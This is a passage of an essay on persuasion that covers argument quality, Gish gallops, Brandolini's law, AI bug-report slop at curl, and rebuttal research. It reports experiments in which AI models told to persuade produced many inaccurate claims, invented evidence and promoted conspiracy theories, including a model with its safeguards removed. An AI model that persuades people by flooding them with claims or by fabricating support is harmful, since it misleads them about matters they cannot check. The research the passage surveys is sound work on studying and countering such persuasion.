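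The rest of the 1984 results aren't circular in this way. The definition doesn't imply that arguments careful readers reject would persuade readers with nothing at stake, or that nine such arguments would persuade careful readers less than three would. But it doesn't explain what made the strong arguments strong.

*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that the early experiments did not separate how desirable the promised effects are from how well the argument supports the claim that they will happen. For example, the accrediting board's highest rating is very attractive, but the quoted sentence gives no reason to believe that the board would award it. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two properties separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* and found that arguments about more desirable effects were more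 persuasive.

A strong argument also did not have to be true. Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can choose topics for which they can write strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information". The students who thought hard about the exam could tell which arguments looked good, but nobody tested whether they could tell which were true, and they had no means of checking.

The effect of argument quality also has less independent confirmation than the number of follow-up studies suggests. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002) notes that many researchers who confirmed the effect used Petty and Cacioppo's own materials. Their results are good evidence about those arguments for that exam, but much weaker evidence about vaccines or tax, where a false claim can look as respectable as a true one.

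### Counting claims in AI conversations

AI systems can produce respectable-looking claims quickly, and researchers can count them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for an average of about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

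The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Some were to use a particular technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values, and one was just to be as persuasive as possible. That plain instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. The instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them most, by 10.6 points. Appeals to moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

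Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. This count is called claim density, but it is a total for the whole conversation, so a longer message can raise it. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all versions of the experiment, and 75% among models fully trained by their developers.

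Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, we can conclude that the instruction to use facts caused both more persuasion and more claims. The link between claims and persuasion is still a correlation, because an instruction to use facts may also change other things, such as how relevant or confident the replies are. The correlation is also imprecise. It averaged 0.76 across the eight instructions, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from almost nonexistent to nearly perfect.

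Another part of the experiment suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent only that reply. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points while adding 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points of the gain, so most of it presumably came from choosing better replies.

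Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues identified as most persuasive produced about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% inaccurate.

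The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. They also told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that produces as many claims as it can may run out of accurate ones.

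### An AI held to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue for most persuasively, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more on the 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

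The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

The researchers also held the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. In the original contest, the AI had written 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

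This is the best evidence that volume matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slowed AI or the normal one. But the slowed AI also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting, so the smaller number of claims may not explain the whole effect. Participants' ratings suggest that the information mattered more than these other differences. They rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. They also found it more human.

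Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, and plotted the average number of claims in each group against its persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups (R² = 0.89), or 75% when they counted only accurate claims. These are correlations between 13 averages, and nobody assigned persuaders a number of claims to make. The lower figure suggests that counting only accurate claims leaves out part of what persuaded people. It doesn't show that false claims work better than true ones, since both kinds were about equally strongly associated with persuasion.

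The number of claims alone doesn't explain the human debaters' persuasiveness very well. Coaching raised their number of claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. Yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they had some other strength that made up for the difference. Consistent with this, when the analysis included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI systems at the same number of claims, though this could just about be chance.

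The debate conditions also favoured fast writers, because the platform blocked pasting and persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. Someone with a file of prepared answers would be much quicker in an ordinary online argument. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion among the human persuaders too, so anyone who can deliver a lot of material may have this advantage.

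### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might make the listener more likely to come across the one argument that appeals to them. Or people might take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong, like the teenager looking at the cigarette advertisement.

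Whether the audience is being reasonable depends on which of these possibilities is true. If each claim adds a little, people are responding to new evidence roughly as they should, provided that the claims are true and people allow for what a one-sided speaker leaves out. If one well-matched argument persuades the listener, the other 36 claims add nothing, and a speaker who knew the listener well could be as persuasive with a single sentence. If people are swayed by the number of claims itself, they are making a mistake, because the AI had instructions to persuade and would have produced a similar number for the opposite policy.

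An experimenter could separate these by fixing the number of claims and varying their content. Another experiment might give one group thirty unrelated facts about a policy and another group the single argument its members had earlier said mattered most to them. If the thirty facts persuaded even people who couldn't remember any of them, their number would be the likely reason.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions based on cues fade faster than opinions based on arguments, so how long the effects lasted gives a small clue about which kind these were. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

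About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that one would expect the opposite if people had merely been impressed by the length of the AI's messages. But the estimate for the humans is so uncertain that the share of their effect that remained could easily have been larger than the AI's. It is more certain that most of the change was gone within a year, whether the AI or humans had caused it.

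It is also easier to change someone's opinion than their behavior. Earlier research by some of the same researchers found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. AI systems outperformed professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but neither had a detectable effect when the same people could donate from a new bonus about four and a half months later.

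### False claims that look sound

Participants in the 2026 experiments were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Inaccurate and accurate claims were also equally associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

This helps to explain why padding seems to hurt in the older experiments and help in the newer ones. Students could see that the comparison with racial discrimination was a bad argument, so nine arguments like it put them off. Elaboration protects people from visibly poor arguments, but inaccurate claims usually aren't visibly poor. A false statistic about immigration or rail fares doesn't look weak to somebody who can't check it, and a careful reader might even find it more persuasive than a true but vaguer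 statement.

Prior knowledge seems to reduce the AI's advantage over human persuaders a little. The AI led by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also have given people less chance to think of counterarguments.

People resist a chatbot more when they learn what it is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave a newer model the fact-heavy instruction from the 2025 experiments and had it talk to 1,500 adults in the UK. It moved opinions by 12.6 points, on issues the researchers had picked because people had proved persuadable on them. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference, since nearly everyone had already realised it was one. When participants also saw its instructions,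 including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, the change fell to 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more.

That fits the finding that a long list of arguments can make its author look biased. But a warning about motives lowers trust in everything the speaker says, true or false. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had read the instructions believed all of the facts less, but still had no way of telling which were wrong.

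### What an opponent might change

In both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant talked to one persuader at a time. The participant could object, but nobody else was there to defend the other side. The persuader was always a claimant, trying to raise agreement with a policy. Other researchers, however, have used similar fact-heavy conversations to weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

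An opponent could point out the false claims that participants couldn't identify themselves. A statistic that had looked respectable might then become a visibly bad argument, like those that made the longer lists backfire in 1984. This might also discredit the speaker's other claims, including the true ones. Researchers on AI debate have tested whether judges still favour the wordier side when both sides can speak, and their results are more direct evidence of an opponent's effect than any experiment with a single persuader.

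But the opponent would need almost an hour to write one reply to each of the AI's 37 claims at the debaters' pace of about 95 seconds per reply. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

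## How does a Gish gallop work, and what answers it?

In a Gish gallop, a speaker makes so many weak or false points that the opponent can't answer them all in the time allowed. People were doing this long before AI systems could. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott, who then ran the National Center for Science Education in the US, named the tactic in 1994 after Duane Gish, a creationist who toured the country debating biologists about evolution.

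Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, describes debates in which the creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour. A typical point was that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had said the fossil record doesn't support gradual evolution. Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, and never doubted that it does. The biologist had to explain this, and why a famous scientist's word wouldn't settle the matter anyway, and by then had dozens of other points to answer.

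A few good answers didn't help much, because listeners left with what Scott calls the "Yeah, but" syndrome. They thought the creationist might have been wrong about radiometric dating, but wondered why the biologist never answered the question about polonium halos.

Scott was writing from experience and did not measure anything. She also reports that most of the audience usually supported the creationist, and that sponsors sometimes advertised only among the faithful. Many of the biologists would probably have lost to any creationist in front of such an audience, so their defeats are weak evidence of how well the gallop itself works.

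### Why more time doesn't help

Suppose a doubter makes twelve points in two minutes, and the claimant needs a minute to answer each one properly. If the claimant also has two minutes, they can answer two points, and the other ten go unanswered.

Longer speeches leave more points unanswered. If both sides have four minutes, the doubter can make 24 points and the claimant can answer four, which leaves 20. The share answered stays at one sixth, because an answer takes six times as long as a point. At this pace, a 45-minute speech would contain 270 points, and answering them all would take four and a half hours.

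The claimant can do better only by giving shorter answers, getting the doubter to make fewer points, or answering several points at once. If eight of the twelve points rely on the same misquoted book, the claimant can answer all eight by spending a minute on the misquotation.

The gallop also works only on an audience that can't check the points. An expert would see that most of the ten are worthless, but anyone else can't tell a bad point that went unanswered from a good one that has no answer. A distracted listener may also take the number of points as a sign of a strong case.

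### When silence counts as agreement

Some judges make the gallop more effective by treating every unanswered argument as conceded. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this rule in 60 policy debates between AI models. Their instructions told the debaters that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded" and that judges would discount a late reply to an early argument. Under these rules, the doubter in the two-minute gallop would win ten points by default, and the claimant couldn't fully recover them in a later speech.

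The rule is sensible when there are few arguments and plenty of time. Suppose a debater who has an answer to a point gives it 95% of the time. Silence is then 20 times as likely when the debater has no answer as when they have one, so it is good evidence that the point is sound. In the gallop, a claimant who could answer all twelve points but has time for only two, picked at random, will be silent on any given point 83% of the time. Silence is now only 1.2 times as likely when the claimant has no answer, so it is almost no evidence that the point is sound, and a judge would be wrong to treat it as a concession.

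Prasad and Nguyen's other rules made a gallop difficult. An opening speech had two or three arguments, and the rebuttal format had room for three replies, each of which had to quote the claim it attacked. Only "major" arguments required an answer, so a judge could ignore trivial ones.

The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of these debates. This does not establish that doubters have an advantage, because both sides had a burden of proof and the rule on dropped arguments applied to both. The AI judges were also unreliable, with only 38.3% of their decisions unanimous. Prasad and Nguyen could not explain the imbalance and did not base their main findings on the verdicts.

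### Brandolini's law

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, proposed in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* before watching a television argument between the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. Brandolini's law became popular in 2014, after someone tweeted a photograph of one of his slides.

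Brandolini took no measurements to support the phrase "an order of magnitude", which means a factor of ten. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and suggests the weaker version that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

Brandolini's principle has clear exceptions. In the comments on *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader points out that mathematicians can dismiss most false proofs of famous conjectures very quickly. The same reader mentions the food researcher Brian Wansink, whose decades of work critics discredited with much less effort. Other readers reply that convincing everyone who had accepted Wansink's conclusions is much harder than finding his mistakes. Both sides have a point, since Brandolini didn't specify whether a refutation must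 persuade the public or only be correct.

Another commenter suggests the law appeals to people partly because of selection bias. Most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it. The nonsense people do refute has already proved unusually persuasive, perhaps because it suits someone's prejudices or has rich supporters, so it is harder than most to discredit.

How much work a refutation takes also depends on what it has to show. Gelman's example is the claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. Proving it false would be hard, perhaps impossible, but showing that the published evidence for it is extremely weak is fairly easy. Brandolini's law therefore often doesn't apply to an opponent who only has to undercut the argument.

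### What checking costs

Some of the best figures come from curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and each report is in effect an objection to the claim that curl is safe. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. That is about 1.5 to 12 hours in total, and some of these people had only about three hours a week for curl.

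In the first half of 2025, about 5% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, and about 20% were what Stenberg calls AI slop. At that rate, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every real vulnerability. Nobody timed the senders, though Stenberg told RedMonk that reporting slop took them no effort. If a report took ten minutes to generate and send, assessing it would have taken 9 to 72 times as long, a range that includes Brandolini's factor of ten.

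The project stopped paying for genuine reports on February 1, 2026. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% were now confirmed vulnerabilities. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though every recent report involved AI. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI models were also improving quickly, so it is hard to say how much.

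The work did not get any lighter. According to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. That makes sense, because a developer can reject a report about a nonexistent function as soon as they look for the function, while a credible report requires someone to work out whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The time needed to answer an objection therefore seems to depend more on how plausible it is than on whether it is false.

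Many of the new objections are true but minor. In 2026, Stenberg discussed a batch of 45 AI findings on his blog. Of these, 36 were ordinary bugs, about five were vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and only one was completely wrong.

Other projects may still have the old problem. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey that found large projects suffered most from slop and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern.

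Stenberg's slides also quote a more dramatic figure from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. But the half hour appears to be an assumption, and a sensible team would start with the 1,000 findings the scan rated highly severe.

Ordinary factual claims take less time to check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people with AI tools checked claims in a data-heavy article. They took 24.3 minutes on average and reached six verdicts each, or about four minutes per verdict. At that pace, the twelve points from the two-minute gallop would take about 49 minutes to check. Checking times vary a lot, though. Volunteers in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) tended to be either quick or slow, probably because some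 claims are easy to check and others need a proper investigation.

Published corrections take longer still. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined 63 election narratives that had been fact-checked. The first fact-check typically appeared four days after the narrative began and three days after it peaked on Twitter. That delay includes the time fact-checkers take to notice a claim and decide whether to check it, so it doesn't measure how much work the correction took.

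Preparation can greatly reduce the work of answering a Gish gallop. The British charity Full Fact checks political debates live with a team of four to ten people. *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* explains that the charity's staff and volunteers built up a 22,785-word file of earlier verdicts during an election campaign. They could reuse these because politicians rarely make brand-new claims. Many gallopers also repeat the points that worked last time, so a refutation that may take a lot of work at first can be reused with almost none.

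### Answering the content or exposing the technique

The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested two kinds of reply in six online experiments, published in 2019, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the US. Participants heard or read a discussion in which someone argued against a vaccine for an invented disease or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. In some versions nobody replied, and in others an advocate answered the content of the argument, exposed the technique behind it, or did both.

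In one version, the critic says nobody should have to get vaccinated until the vaccine is 100% safe. An advocate can answer the content by describing the vaccine's good safety record, or expose the technique by explaining that this is an impossible expectation, because no medical product, including aspirin, can be 100% safe.

The table shows how much each reply protected people's attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated or act on climate change. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another, and 0.2 to 0.5 usually counts as a small to medium effect.

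| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the content, compared with not doing so | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Exposing the technique, compared with not doing so | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Doing both, compared with only one | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Any reply, compared with none | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Both kinds of reply worked. The gain from combining them was too small to distinguish from zero, so an advocate with little time may need only one. Schmid and Betsch also found no sign that replying backfired. In exploratory analyses, replies seemed to help most among US conservatives, who were also more affected by the critic.

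These replies limited the damage, but participants' attitudes still tended to be worse after the discussion than before. Schmid and Betsch therefore think an advocate should refuse to take part if refusing would cancel the event, and should otherwise attend. Scott had always turned down formal debates, but the experiments support her only when refusing would keep the creationist from speaking.

The experiments did not test a Gish gallop. In the example exchange that Schmid and Betsch print, the critic makes essentially one argument, and the advocate's reply is longer than the attack. The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear how long the protection lasts.

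Exposing techniques looks promising against a gallop, though, because there are fewer techniques than claims. Schmid and Betsch list five: fake experts, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, impossible expectations, and misrepresentation or false logic. If seven of the doubter's twelve points are cherry-picked studies, the claimant can explain cherry-picking once, show it in one study, and say the other six have the same problem. The audience then has to take the claimant's word for those six, unless someone checks them.

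Later studies tested other ways to improve a reply. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports a first experiment in which adding more scientists as advocates had no clear effect, with a tentative sign that it helped if one of them delivered a rebuttal. Being rude makes little difference either way, according to *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*.

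Short, clever replies may be less persuasive than literal explanations, which would make it harder to answer a quick point quickly. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) studied answers to the question "why are there still monkeys?", which people ask as if it disproved evolution. Participants found literal explanations of the mistake more persuasive than analogies that imitated the question.

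### Fewer points and more time

Scott proposed a format that would make the gallop harder. The creationist speaks for ten minutes on one agreed topic, the biologist replies for five, and the creationist gets two more. They then swap roles for the next topic. A speaker who spends ten seconds on each point can still make 60 points in ten minutes, so the time limit does little alone. The restriction to one topic helps more, because the points are likely to share assumptions that the biologist can attack together. Scott reports that Gish's institute refused to debate whenever it was offered this format.

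A direct limit on the number of points is simpler. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026) describes a similar limit that open-source projects now use. Since June 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub has let projects restrict how many proposed code changes an outsider can have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit has to wait until the project accepts or closes one of their earlier changes. Projects can exempt people they trust, which matters because a limit on numbers also stops people who have many good points.

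Another approach is to make the sender do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them to six projects. People have also suggested to Stenberg that curl charge a refundable fee for reports, but he thought this rather hostile for an open project.

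Conversation and writing both offer some protection. Scott was happy to appear on radio with Gish because she could interrupt him and ask what his model predicted. Writing has no time limit, so an author can answer the main point in the text and the rest in a separate document. But readers can lose patience, so the author still has to decide what comes first.

In *How to Combat Firehosing* (2019), the neurologist Steven Novella recommends asking the doubter to pick the argument they find most convincing, and discussing only that one until both sides are satisfied. If it turns out to be false, he asks whether they still trust the source of the others. Letting the doubter choose is a good idea because if their favourite argument fails, the rest are probably no better. A claimant who picks the easiest targets gives the audience no reason to doubt the remaining points. Novella offers this method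 as advice from experience, and it works only on someone who is willing to choose an argument and stick to it.

### Can AI answer everything?

An AI system could answer all twelve points in seconds. If each answer is about 150 words, or a minute of speech, the full reply is about 1,800 words, compared with 300 for the attack. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need seven and a half minutes to read it, before checking anything. If the doubter also has an AI system and raises two new objections to each answer, there are 24 objections in the next round and 48 in the one after that.

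AI therefore spares people the work of writing a refutation, but readers still have to judge it. Something similar happened at curl, where Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. He wishes people would at least write the first paragraph themselves. The reader may also be unable to tell a sound answer from a false one.

People spend less effort on checking when a machine can do it. According to Chiang, nobody at curl spends time on a proposed code change until it has passed about 200 automated tests, which is why these submissions have not overwhelmed the project. Stenberg also welcomes the code that AI systems now often supply to reproduce a bug, because it lets developers see that the bug exists. Deciding whether the bug is a security problem still takes judgement, and the AI systems often get that wrong.

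In a debate about vaccines or tax, the equivalent would be a reply that links each claim to a passage the reader can check in a few seconds. Such a reply would settle whether someone misquoted Gould, but not whether healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

### Telling a gallop from a long argument

Someone who can't answer twelve good arguments can also call them a Gish gallop and object only to their number. Many independent lines of evidence support evolution, for example, and a biologist who listed them at ten seconds each would sound a lot like Gish.

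People disagree about whether the points in a Gish gallop have to be false. Scott's later definition, which NCSE quotes from a 2023 newspaper column, covers a flood of information "accurate or not". *Gish gallop*, an entry on the website Wordorigins, reserves the term for lies and calls a torrent of accurate, relevant facts "squid ink". On Scott's definition, calling something a Gish gallop criticizes the format but gives no reason to reject any of the points.

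The term also came from one side of a bitter dispute. A writer at Patheos who rejects Darwinian evolution hesitates to call it a fair description of Gish, partly because Scott was Gish's opponent. Commentators now use the term in party politics too. Scientific American's opinion piece *Trump’s ‘Gish Gallop’ Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024) advised Kamala Harris to call Donald Trump a liar without refuting each lie. Doing so is riskier than giving the replies Schmid and Betsch tested, in which the advocate explained what was wrong with the argument. As Novella admits, propagandists can make the same accusation against honest people.

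A fairer test is to pick a few of the points at random, examine them properly, and see how the speaker responds if one fails. If six of twelve points are false, three picked at random will all be true only 9% of the time. Picking at random matters because a critic who is free to choose can find a weak point in almost any long argument.

One failed check doesn't prove that someone is galloping. If a careful speaker has made two mistakes in twelve points, three random checks will still find at least one of them 45% of the time. But the careful speaker can withdraw the point, say how much the case depended on it, and stop using it, while a galloper moves on to the next point and uses the refuted one again in the next debate. The test can't show whether a galloper is dishonest, since many, Novella notes, are sincerely repeating a long list that impressed them.

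## Is it easier to lower a belief than to raise it?

A galloper who attacks a claim wants listeners to be less sure of it. To test whether that is easier than making them more sure, researchers need to keep the speaker, audience and topic the same and vary only whether the argument supports or attacks the claim.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that came close to this, with 3,996 US adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to talk with an AI that argued for the theory or against it. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants then rated the theory again. No group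 had a neutral conversation for comparison, but earlier experiments with the same method found almost no change in belief after a neutral conversation.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Participants' belief in the theory started at about 55 points on average. The AI's arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and its arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6. The 1.5-point difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.0 to 4.0), so any advantage for either direction was probably small.

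The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, the third used the same model with instructions to make only accurate claims, and the fourth used newer models. In all but the third, the models were allowed to invent evidence for either side.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
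| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The three newer models in the table differed in whether they were better at raising or lowering belief, but on average they moved it about 20 points in either direction. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was given that instruction, and belief fell by 14 points instead of rising.

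### The largest changes

The averages don't show how differently the changes were distributed. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards rejecting it, while only 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far towards accepting it. Costello and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment. The AI convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, and convinced a smaller number to abandon one almost completely.

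The scale may explain some of this gap, though probably not all of it. A rating could rise by 40 points only if it started at 60 or lower, and fall by 40 only if it started at 40 or higher. Starting ratings averaged 55 with a standard deviation of about 11, so if they followed a bell curve, roughly two thirds of participants had room for the rise and nine tenths had room for the fall.

### What accuracy and correction changed

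The instruction to use only accurate claims hardly changed the effect of arguing against the theories, but it cut the effect of arguing for them by about two thirds. One reason is that the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started by listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points.

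Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's. The remaining gap between the two directions was about 3 points and only just statistically significant. The researchers had not registered this experiment in advance, so the exact size of the gap should be treated with some caution.

The case for a theory did not depend on false claims. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the claims supporting the theories were false, but the most accurate quarter of the conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points. A speaker can mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, and a fact-checker who examines each sentence separately will find little wrong.

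People easily gave up the beliefs they had gained when the AI argued for a theory. They first read that it might have lied to them, and then talked to a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the second.

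The correction moved people further than the original argument had, which may be evidence that lowering a belief is easier. But the correction had several advantages. The belief was only minutes old, the second AI had a transcript of everything the first one had written, and participants had just learned that their source might have made things up, which few doubters can show about an opponent.

### What people would say in public

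In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody posted anything.

Here the case against the theory had a much larger effect than the case for it. After the case against, the share of participants who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After the case for, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and did not clearly change with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, the case against a theory moved posts about three times as much as the case for it.

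The difference appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false, because doing so can damage their reputation. People may set a higher standard of proof for repeating a conspiracy theory than for dismissing one, since it is more embarrassing to repeat a false theory in public than to dismiss a true one. If so, an opponent of the theory can keep people from spreading it without changing what they privately believe.

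### Why this is not a pure test of doubt

These participants were already unsure before the conversation began, so the AI arguing against a theory had to do more than cast doubt on it. It had to convince them of a claim of its own, that the theory was false.

The AI could also offer another explanation of the facts. For example, when it corrected the theory about chemical spraying, it explained that the trails behind planes are contrails. That gives people something to believe in place of the theory, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the objections from the effect of the new explanation.

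Conspiracy theories also often consist largely of doubts about an official account. Someone who argues that the Moon landings were fake can talk mostly about supposed problems with the photographs and say very little about how anyone faked the landings. In such a conversation, the AI arguing for the theory would cast much of the doubt.

Finally, an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so lowering belief usually meant moving people towards the truth. If doubt and truth each had a large advantage, the AI arguing against the theories should have won easily. It didn't when both sides were free to make things up, which suggests that at least one of the advantages is not large, unless inventing evidence helped the other side enough to cancel both. When the AI had to be accurate, the case against the theories did do better, but that could be due entirely to truth.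 To separate the effects of doubt and truth, researchers would also need an AI that argues against true beliefs, as lone advisers sometimes do in experiments on AI debate.

### Mock jurors and the other suspect

A criminal trial is closer to a test of doubt, because a defence lawyer only has to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt. In *This Other Dude Did It!*, Tenney, Cleary and Spellman (2009) gave 253 students the transcript of a fictional trial in which Richard Wilson is accused of murdering his wife. The evidence included fingerprints on the weapon, a history of domestic violence and no sign of forced entry, but there were no eyewitnesses.

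In one version, Wilson's lawyer rebutted each piece of evidence and argued that the prosecution had not proved its case. Of the students who read this version, 73% found Wilson guilty. In other versions, the lawyer also argued that one, two or three of the witnesses could have committed the murder. With one alternative suspect, 35% found Wilson guilty. Adding a second or third suspect made no clear further difference.

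The alternative didn't have to be more convincing than the prosecution's story. Students still thought Wilson was more likely to be guilty than any other suspect, but many no longer thought this was enough to convict him.

But when the students heard about the new suspect, they also learned new facts. In one version, the victim's stepbrother was a gambler who did not get along with her and stood to inherit because of her death. Those facts are evidence, so it was reasonable for the students to become less sure. The experiment also had no version without the rebuttals, so we can't tell how much effect the rebuttals had on their own. Without them, more than 73% of the students might have convicted.

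Hahn and Hartmann (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt and Alternative Hypotheses*, analyse how much an alternative suspect should matter. In their example, Alice is on trial for murder, and there are several pieces of evidence against her. Her lawyer doesn't challenge any of them, but tells the jury that Alice's neighbour Jane also had access to the shed where the weapon was kept.

Suppose a juror is 93% sure of Alice's guilt and gives Jane a 1% chance of being the murderer. The juror then learns that Jane had access to the shed, which is five times as likely if she did it as if she didn't. Jane's probability rises to about 5% and Alice's falls to about 89%. This small change takes Alice below the 91% standard that Blackstone's ratio implies. A juror who had already allowed for Jane's access learns nothing new, so they shouldn't change their mind.

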